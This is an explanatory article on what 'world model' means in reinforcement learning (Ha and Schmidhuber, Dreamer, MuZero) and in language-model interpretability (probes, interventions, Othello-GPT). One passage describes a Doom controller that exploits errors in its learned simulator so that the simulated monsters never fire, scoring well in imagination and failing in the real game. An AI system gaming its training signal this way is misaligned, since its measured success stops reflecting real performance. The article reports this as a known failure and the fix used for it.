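# What "world model" means in reinforcement learning and in language-model interpretability

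## The ideas behind both uses of "world model"

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a part of a system that represents the system's surroundings. Researchers agree on little beyond that. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, the phrase means a component that predicts what an action will do. People who study the insides of language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually mean activity inside a network from which an observer can read the current state of the world the text is about.

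The two uses meet in a public disagreement about language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word of many texts "is learning a world model". Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, contrasts this claim with the opposite view of Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who now runs a company built on world models. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun defined a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

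Taken literally, Sutskever's and LeCun's statements don't contradict each other. Sutskever was talking about a compressed representation of the world, and a network might have a good one without being able to compute how an action would change things. They surely disagree about facts too, since LeCun regards the language-model approach as a dead end. But because they use "world model" differently, it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement is about facts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall heated conversations in which "it's not clear what people are actually arguing about".

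Two longer names distinguish the two meanings. A *learned dynamics model* is a trained component that predicts the results of actions and that a program can run forward step by step. A *state representation* is activity inside a network from which a simple function can recover the state of the world.

### Five cells in a row

A toy world can illustrate the vocabulary. It has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. A walker starts in cell 1 and can move one cell left (L) or right (R). Moves into a wall are illegal, so the walker can't play L in cell 1 or R in cell 5. The sequence R R L takes the walker to cell 2, then cell 3, then back to cell 2.

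The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. Here the state is only the cell number, because a walker in cell 2 has the same options whether it got there by R or by R R L. An *action* is a move. The *transition function*, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, written P(s′ | s, a). R always moves the walker from cell 3 to cell 4, so P(4 | 3, R) = 1. If the floor were slippery and one step in ten failed and left the walker in place, P(4 | 3, R) would be 0.9 and P(3 | 3, R) would be 0.1.

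An *observation* is what the agent receives, and it can contain less information than the state. If a display shows the cell number, the observation and the state are the same. If the agent instead has a sensor that only detects a wall on either side, cells 2, 3 and 4 all give the same reading. The agent then has to work out its cell from the history, meaning every reading and move so far. A network typically does this with a *latent state*, a vector of numbers that it updates as it goes and uses in place of the raw observation. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), calls such a latent state "belief-like" because the network infers it from the history.

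A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, for instance "always R". A *reward* is a number that the environment gives the agent after a move. In this example, a move into cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under its policy. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ at each step, so the value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always R", cell 4 has value 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has about 0.73.

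### Acting with a model and without one

An agent can learn to reach cell 5 without learning what R does. *Model-free* reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, or estimates of value, directly from the rewards the agent receives. The result might be a table that contains the entry "cell 3: play R" but doesn't record that R leads to cell 4.

*Model-based* reinforcement learning uses a transition function to try out moves before making them. Designers write this function by hand or train it from experience. From cell 2, the agent can run R R R through the model and get cells 3, 4 and 5 and a predicted reward of 1 before it moves. Such a sequence of predicted steps is called a *rollout*. If the reward moves to cell 1, the model-based agent can keep what it has learned about L and R and plan again, whereas the model-free table is now wrong and needs new experience to correct it.

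Zidan and colleagues define the narrow reinforcement-learning sense of "world model" as a trained transition function and a trained reward predictor. The designers decide where such a model sits and how it learns, so nobody has to search for it; as Li and colleagues put it, "there is no mystery involved".

Predicting what comes next is not quite enough, though. A network trained on records of walkers who only ever played R will correctly predict cell 4 after cell 3 every time, but it will have learned nothing about L. Choosing between L and R requires knowing the probability of a future given that someone *sets* the action from outside. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the probability of the same future given the history alone, and argue that a model meant for decisions has to get the first probability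 right.

### Looking inside a network that sees only moves

Language models learn by *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Li calls this a "guess-the-next-word game" in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*.

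We can do the same with the toy world. We drop the reward, let the walks continue past cell 5, write out thousands of legal walks as strings of L and R, and train a network to predict the next letter. The network sees only the letters, not the cells. After R R L both moves are legal, but after R R L L only R is. A network that never puts probability on an illegal move therefore behaves as though it kept track of the cell.

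Behaviour alone doesn't show what is inside a network. There are only 162 legal walks of ten moves, so a plain table could list the permitted next moves for each. Li and colleagues make the same point about tic-tac-toe. A program could predict every board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but calling that a model of the game seems unhelpful to them. Their definition therefore concerns a network's internals, not its accuracy.

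A network's *internal activity*, or its activations, consists of the lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, between input and output. A *probe* is a simple function, often linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from those numbers. For the walks, they would record the activations after many sequences, label each record with the true cell, fit the probe on some of the records, and test it on sequences not used for fitting.

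The probe has to be simple. As Mitchell (2025) points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a powerful probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the state itself, so its success would not show that the network had done so. Even a simple probe has a problem in the five-cell example. Because illegal moves never occur, the cell number always equals 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is a linear function of the raw input. A linear probe could compute the cell from the moves without the network, so its success on the activations would prove little. Li and colleagues require a comparison between probing the activations and probing the raw input before they call a world model "learned".

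A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they edit the network's activations and check whether the output changes to match. After R R L, the network should give some probability to both letters. If researchers edit the activations to encode cell 1 instead of cell 2, and the rest of the network relies on those activations, the probability of L should fall to almost nothing.

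Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network generated negative text when that neuron was held at zero and positive text when it was held at one. The better-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. As an example outside language models, Li and colleagues cite Wijmans and colleagues, who in 2023 reported map-like representations in navigation agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning. By design, those agents had no learned dynamics model, but they may still have had a state representation.

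### A shared ancestor

Both meanings descend from the work of the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik suggested that thought predicts events in three steps. It translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into the world. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will hold a train without building it. Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level.

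Craik's best-known sentence imagines an organism that carries in its head a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions". The mention of actions is often left out. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, for example, replaces it with an ellipsis. The shortened quotation fits a state representation well enough, but the full sentence describes something more, because trying out alternatives takes both a symbol for the present situation and a way of getting from that symbol to the next.

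Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a small world of blocks. But hand-built models didn't scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, writing that "the world is its own best model".

Neural networks offered a way to train the model instead. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) described two recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can carry a memory. A controller network chose actions. A model network received the last input and the controller's action and tried to predict the next input, including "pain" and "pleasure" units that signalled reinforcement. Training the model minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual inputs. The controller then learned through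 the model, whose predictions were used to find which changes to the controller's weights would bring less pain. The real environment cannot provide this information directly.

In one test, the system had to balance a pole on a cart without any information about speeds, so the current input alone didn't determine the best action. Before learning, the system failed after about 25 steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some runs lasted over 1,000 steps. The best results came with a "perfect model" that the experimenters had written as equations, rather than with a trained one.

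In *Deep Learning*, a history of his own work that he has revised up to 2026, Schmidhuber (2019) says that he introduced recurrent networks as general-purpose world models in 1990 and used the term for them then. He also credits others with simpler, non-recurrent systems from 1987 on. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) also used the term, in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, for a network that they trained and then planned with by chaining copies of it. In all this early work the world model was a learned dynamics model, as it was in the 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber that made the term popular.

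### How the phrase spread

Yu and colleagues trace how the label later spread to programs that generate video. Video was plentiful and records with reliable action labels were scarce, so many researchers trained networks on footage to predict how a scene would continue. They called the results world models whether or not anyone could control what happened next. Some of these generators later accepted actions as input, and people began to use them as simulators. Other models predicted abstract features of the future instead of pixels, and still others served mainly to produce training data for robots. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of object that the term now covers.

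The term entered language-model research for a different reason. In a talk that the MIT research centre CBMM published as *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas recalls that older language models produced short grammatical strings, and nobody needed to suppose that the models represented what the strings meant. Once models could tell long stories about complicated, counterfactual situations, string manipulation seemed a poor explanation, and it became popular to speak of world models inside them. In this use, researchers hypothesize that a network contains a world model even though nobody designed it to.

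Andreas has also proposed a scale of models, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can show tomorrow's positions but not what would happen if the sun were heavier, which requires a simulator that includes gravity. Li and colleagues place their own definition at the level of the map and leave the effects of actions to future work. A learned dynamics model must at least predict future states, as an orrery does, and take the agent's actions into account. In 2025, Mitchell saw little evidence of detailed causal simulators inside language models, though she allowed that their tracking of who does what in a story might count as orrery-like.

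Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "world model". Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and found that the technical meaning "varies considerably" between communities. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves an agent's performance, so reports of strong progress can't be compared. In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* still named the lack of "a precise and shared conceptual foundation" as a fundamental obstacle.

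New definitions of "world model" keep appearing, and they still disagree. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to compressed models of how the *physical* world changes state. Read strictly, that definition excludes Othello and the five cells. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) starts from the standard equations for transitions, observations and rewards, but objects that many tasks satisfy them without doing what a world model is for. Companies have added to the disagreement. Wei Yingzi (2026), in a *Beijing News* report from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that almost every company's definition matched what the company already made.

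The two main senses of "world model" differ sharply. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that, under their definition, the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one.

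## Reinforcement learning: a learned model of what actions do

In reinforcement learning, whether a network counts as a world model depends on what it computes, regardless of what a probe would find inside it. Trying out actions in a model is most useful when a bad action could do damage, as with a partly trained robot. A model can also help test an agent after training. The model in *DreamTest* (2026) predicts both what happens in an episode and when it ends, so a program can generate whole episodes and search for situations in which a trained agent would fail.

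Designers can test such a model directly by giving it a state and an action and comparing its prediction with what happens. They may find that it is accurate for some states and actions but not others.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's two agents

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, split an agent into three parts. V, for vision, is a network that learns to squeeze each video frame into a short vector z and to rebuild the frame from it. M, for memory, is a recurrent network whose hidden state h carries information from earlier steps. It takes in z, h and the agent's action a, and outputs a probability distribution over the next z:

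P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

This is a transition function with latent vectors in place of cells. C, the controller, picks the action with a linear formula, aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b. V and M together are the world model. In a car-racing game, they had about 4.8 million parameters in total, and C had 867.

First, an agent acting at random played 10,000 episodes. V learned to compress the recorded frames, and M learned to predict the next compressed frame, both without any information about rewards. An evolutionary search, which tries many variants and builds on the best, then set C's weights based on the scores C earned in the real game.

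The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 trials. When C received only z, the agent averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding a layer to C raised the average to 788, so part of the shortfall came from C's simplicity. With both z and h, and without the extra layer, the agent averaged 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the game's leaderboard.

In this agent, M updates h as the real frames come in, and C uses h as extra input. The agent never plans, which would mean running M forward to compare ways of taking a corner. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the gain to the information h contains about likely futures. So in the racing experiment, the dynamics model contributed a good internal representation, which makes it closer to the interpretability sense of "world model" than its reputation suggests.

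The second experiment does run M forward. In a scenario from the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the agent has to dodge them for up to 2,100 time steps. The task counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to predict the agent's death as well as the next z, then trained C entirely in M's rollouts, without running the game.

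Some of the first controllers exploited M's errors by moving in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing or made half-formed fireballs vanish. M had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom produces. Optimising a controller against M tends to lead it into those situations, because M's mistakes there can raise the score. C also had access to M's hidden state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory.

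The remedy was a temperature setting, τ, which controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next z. The average number of steps survived changed as follows:

| Temperature τ | In M's rollouts | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent moving at random survived 210 steps in the real game. At τ = 0.10, M was almost deterministic and its monsters never fired, so the controller learned nothing about dodging and did slightly worse than the random agent in the real game. Rollouts in M alone could not have revealed the problem, since the two settings with the highest scores in M had the lowest scores in the real game. More randomness made M's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Even at the best setting, survival times in the real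 game had a standard deviation of 556 steps.

### Dreamer

Both of these tasks were simple enough for random play to produce useful data. For harder ones, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts, collects new data and retrains the model. The Dreamer series works this way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, whose world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. The latent state has two parts, a memory h and a randomly drawn part z, and three functions update them:

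- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) updates the memory with the previous latent state and action.
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) draws z from the memory and the current observation x.
- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ) draws a prediction of z from the memory alone.

Other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the observation. Training pulls the prediction p towards q, which is conditioned on the observation. It also requires the latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. Without that requirement, the network could make z trivial to predict by storing no information in it.

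Once p is good enough, the program can run without new observations. It starts from a real latent state, chooses an action, updates h, draws ẑ from p and repeats. In the five-cell world with a wall sensor, h would hold what the moves and readings so far imply about the walker's cell, and p would predict what the next reading will add.

The policy network, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor, learns from rollouts of this kind that are 16 steps long. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of what comes after those steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead, so Dreamer uses rollouts only for training. With one set of settings, Dreamer 3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 as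 *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

Dreamer 3 had to play a game while learning it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft without playing it, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of a recurrent network. One part of the model compresses the video frames, and another predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate the recordings and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model's rollouts.

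Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes. That rate is low, since experienced human players need about 20 minutes on average, but no earlier agent had found diamonds by learning from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to diamonds, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images.

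In a separate test of the model without the agent, a human player tried to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each of several Minecraft models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, the best competitor. When the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures the player never built. It seems to have predicted what usually follows such a scene instead of what this player's actions would cause, the confusion Yu and colleagues warn about. Dreamer 4's design guards against this confusion in two ways. The policy shares the transformer with the dynamics model, but information about the current task can't flow into the predictions, so the agent can affect them only through its actions. The designers also excluded the recordings they had selected for success from the dynamics training, to avoid over-optimistic predictions.

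With action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, Dreamer 4 achieved 85% or 100% of the benefit of labelling everything, depending on the measure of image similarity. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Dreamer 4 is the latest published version of Dreamer, according to Hafner's website. Hafner now heads Embo, a robotics company. In a November announcement, Embo (2026) describes a robot model that learns from internet video and practises in imagined scenarios, but gives no results. Other groups have merged the policy and the world model further. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains a single network to propose actions and generate images of their consequences before it acts. The world model is no longer a separate part, but designers can still give the network an action and check the image it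 predicts.

### MuZero and value equivalence

Dreamer's latent state has to contain enough to redraw the screen. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) objects that this can make an agent focus on details that are visually rich but irrelevant to the task, and introduces a variant, Dreamer-CDP, that doesn't reconstruct pixels. MuZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had already gone much further. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its model to predict only what a planner needs. It consists of three functions:

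- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns past observations into a latent state. (This h is a function, not the hidden state of the earlier models.)
- The dynamics function, rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a latent state and an imagined action and returns a reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function, pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ), returns a suggested policy and a value.

Unlike Dreamer, MuZero plans before every move. A tree search runs many action sequences through g. The search uses p to choose which actions to try and v to evaluate the resulting states, then favours the move it explored most.

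For training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, encodes the first position, feeds the actual moves through g for five steps, and adds up the errors:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalises large parameters θ. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the next few rewards plus an estimate of later ones. The policy target is the distribution of moves that the search produced. No term compares sᵏ with the real board, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

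MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best model-free method on 42 of 57 Atari games.

This design is based on *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent if, from the same real starting state, the total reward along a path through the model equals the total reward along the corresponding real path. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition from Grimm and colleagues, which uses a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. For every policy and function in those sets, the model must correctly predict the rewards of the next k steps plus the discounted value of the state reached. A model can therefore be value equivalent for some policies and wrong for others.

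The five-cell world shows how little such a model may need to contain. Suppose a move into an odd-numbered cell earns a reward of 1, a move into an even-numbered cell earns 0, and the walk never ends. Every move, L or R, takes the walker from odd to even or back, so a model with just two latent states, "odd" and "even", predicts every reward on every legal walk. It also predicts the correct values under any policy. With γ = 0.9, an even cell has a value of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and an odd cell has 0.9 times that, about 4.74. But cells 1, 3 and 5 share one latent state, so no probe could recover from it which of them the walker is in.

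The policy term in MuZero's full loss requires more than this. The search can return only R in cell 1, only L in cell 5, and either move in cell 3, so a model that merges these cells can't match the search's output in all three. The model must also distinguish cells 2 and 4, because L leads from cell 2 to cell 1, which has one legal move, and from cell 4 to cell 3, which has two. The walls therefore force the model to keep track of the cell. If the track were a closed ring of six cells, both moves would always be legal, and the model would again only need to distinguish odd cells from even ones.

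### What researchers found inside

Value equivalence permits a model to discard most of the state, but a trained model may keep it anyway. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state consists of position and velocity. When they plotted MuZero's latent states, they found most of the position-velocity grid, bent and stretched, although the training objective included neither quantity. This fits the odd-even example, since the value in MountainCar depends on both quantities and a model that discarded one would predict badly.

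De Vries and colleagues also followed one sequence of moves in two ways, once by encoding every real observation with h, and once by encoding only the first observation and computing the later latent states with g. The two paths ran through different regions of the latent space, because no term in the loss keeps them together. A probe that decodes the state correctly from encoded observations might therefore fail on the latent states that MuZero computes with g while planning. They proposed two additions to the loss, one that penalises the gap between the paths and one that trains a decoder to rebuild the observation from the latent state.

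MuZero's models are not fully value equivalent either. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short horizons, but their errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that produced the training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents later learned. This matters for planning because a search is unlikely to find a good policy that its model undervalues.

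To test how much the model contributed, He and colleagues removed the learned policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value estimates with random rollouts in the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The policy normally keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They speculate that MuZero succeeds partly because its model provides a richer representation of values and policies. This resembles the role of M in the racing car.

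MuZero's learned model may be more reliable for planning in board games than in Atari games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it did as well as the exact rules even when each search ran about a hundred times longer than in training. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared board games with Atari games by training MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into images. For 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards were accurate for short rollouts and blurry by step 20. In three Atari games the images deteriorated sooner, and in Breakout the ball could be missing before any rollout began. Planning corrected some of the errors because a tree search averages values over many imagined positions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in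 Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches of thousands of simulations per move made play worse. The decoder was trained together with MuZero, so an ordinary MuZero may retain less of the board than these images suggest.

Models trained to predict the screen should retain more of it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied probes to two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, and DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the games' memory and scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

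In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In Breakout, they reached 0.85 and 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position, but only 0.58 and 0.57 for its height. R² was above 0.99 for the paddle and the score, but this is weak evidence that the networks learned anything, since a linear probe on the raw pixels did about as well. For the ball, the raw-pixel probe did worse than guessing the average, so the networks had made the ball's position easier to read. In IRIS, most of this improvement came before the transformer, which does the predicting. Probing the part that turns frames into tokens already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. Zhang cautions that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer tracks over time.

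Zhang also shifted IRIS's hidden states in the direction that a probe had found for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and the paper concludes that the model uses these representations. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change a network's output more. The measure also captures only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit had put it.

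## Interpretability: the world's state represented inside a network

Interpretability researchers who say that some networks have a "world model" mean that these networks work out the state of the world and predict the next token from it. A network can also predict well by memorising correlations, such as which moves tend to follow which. Researchers call these surface statistics, and a network that relies on them will probably fail on inputs unlike its training data. Because many histories lead to the same state, a network that predicts from the state can handle histories that were not in its training data. To support this claim, researchers have to find the state inside the network, show that the network itself computed it, and show that the predictions depend on it.

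### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of such moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. Nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours or that discs had colours.

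They trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both were trained only to predict the next move, not to win. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

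They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The lowest error rates across the layers were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so the important comparison is between the trained and untrained networks. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks, whereas two-layer probes did far better. A two-layer probe can do some computing of its own, but it was wrong on a quarter of the squares on the untrained network, so its own computing can't explain most of the improvement.

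The intervention provided the strongest evidence. The researchers chose one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activity and would otherwise partly restore the original disc. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N most probable moves and counted the mismatches. Over 1,000 positions, mismatches averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it.

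In another 1,000 cases, they edited the activations to encode boards that no legal game can reach. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have recalled the right answers for these boards from games it had memorised.

### My discs and yours

Linear probes had failed, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe on the random-game network then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white.

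The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network can use a single rule for whoever moves next by representing discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A linear probe for colour uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't switch between these meanings and fails even though the information is there. A failed linear probe may therefore only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong feature.

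The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of "your" discs into "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

They also found signs that the network doesn't always rely on the board. If it computes the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in the earlier layer, and more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be using a shortcut based on which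 squares are empty and a few features of their surroundings.

Yet editing the board still worked after move 30, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. In their 2025 paper on definitions, Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" despite having a world model. In such cases, they write, the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

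### When a state representation counts as a world model

That 2025 paper, whose lead author also led the Othello-GPT study, turns the experimental method into a definition. A network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. Researchers cut it at some layer into two parts, so that f = f₂∘f₁. The first part, f₁, computes the internal activity Z from the input, and f₂ computes the output from Z. The other terms are as follows:

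| Symbol | Role | Five cells | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The walk so far | The game so far |
| α | Turns the world into input | Writes down the letters | Writes down the moves |
| M | The simplified state | The cell number | The contents of each square |
| φ₁ | Maps the world to M | Looks up the current cell | Looks at the board |
| g | Maps Z to M | A probe for the cell | A probe for the board |

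The activity Z contains a world model M if

φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α

This means we can get from the world to M in two ways and reach the same answer. We can look at the walker or the board directly, or we can write down the moves, run them through the first part of the network and apply the probe. In practice, the two answers need to agree only to a good approximation.

Both φ₁ and g must belong to classes of simple functions that the researchers choose in advance. Otherwise, a researcher could pick any g, define φ₁ as its output, and claim to have found a world model. "Simple" usually means linear for g, but for φ₁ it often has to mean something that a person can describe or label, a criterion that Li and colleagues admit is vague.

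A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input. The five-cell world fails this test because the cell number (1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls) is a linear function of the moves.

A small change to the rules gives a different result. Suppose the walker may bump into a wall, so that L in cell 1 is legal and leaves it there. The two-move walks from cell 1 now end as follows:

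- L L ends in cell 1.
- L R ends in cell 2.
- R L ends in cell 1.
- R R ends in cell 3.

A linear function gives each letter a fixed contribution at each position, so its values for L L and R R must have the same total as its values for L R and R L. The actual totals are 4 and 3, so no linear function of the moves gives the cell. If a linear probe on the activations recovered the cell, the network must have computed part of the mapping from moves to cell.

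Othello has both kinds of feature. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, since a square outside the centre is occupied once its token has appeared. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore didn't count an empty-or-occupied probe as evidence. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A disc's colour isn't a linear function of the moves. A new disc flips its neighbour only if another disc of the mover's colour lies at the far end of the line, so the effect of a move depends on the board that earlier moves produced, and fixed contributions can't capture it any more than they can capture the bumps.

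A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute M from the output. This condition excludes cases where the task requires the representation, such as finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment. The original five-cell world meets this condition. If each legal move is equally likely, the correct probability of R is 1 in cell 1, 0 in cell 5 and 0.5 in cells 2, 3 and 4, so the output doesn't distinguish those three cells.

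Finally, a world model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. Formally, some function φ₂ must predict an aspect of the output from M alone. In Othello, φ₂ would take a board and return its legal moves. Li and colleagues suggest testing this on activity that no ordinary input produces, because on ordinary inputs a representation the network ignores could still match the output perfectly. Both depend on the same moves. The edits to Othello-GPT, especially those that encoded unreachable boards, are tests of this kind.

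By these conditions, the evidence for a world model in Othello-GPT is stronger than the evidence for maps of the real world in language models. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported that language models contain linear representations of geographical and historical features. Li and colleagues reply that more work is needed to show that the models learned these representations. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, presumably because texts tend to mention nearby places together. A probe may therefore recover a map that was already in the text's statistics.

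### Worlds that exist only in a prompt

Othello-GPT learned a single world from millions of games. General language models also have to handle worlds they first encounter in a prompt. Li and colleagues speculate that in such models, researchers can at most hope to find *local* world models, which apply only in certain contexts.

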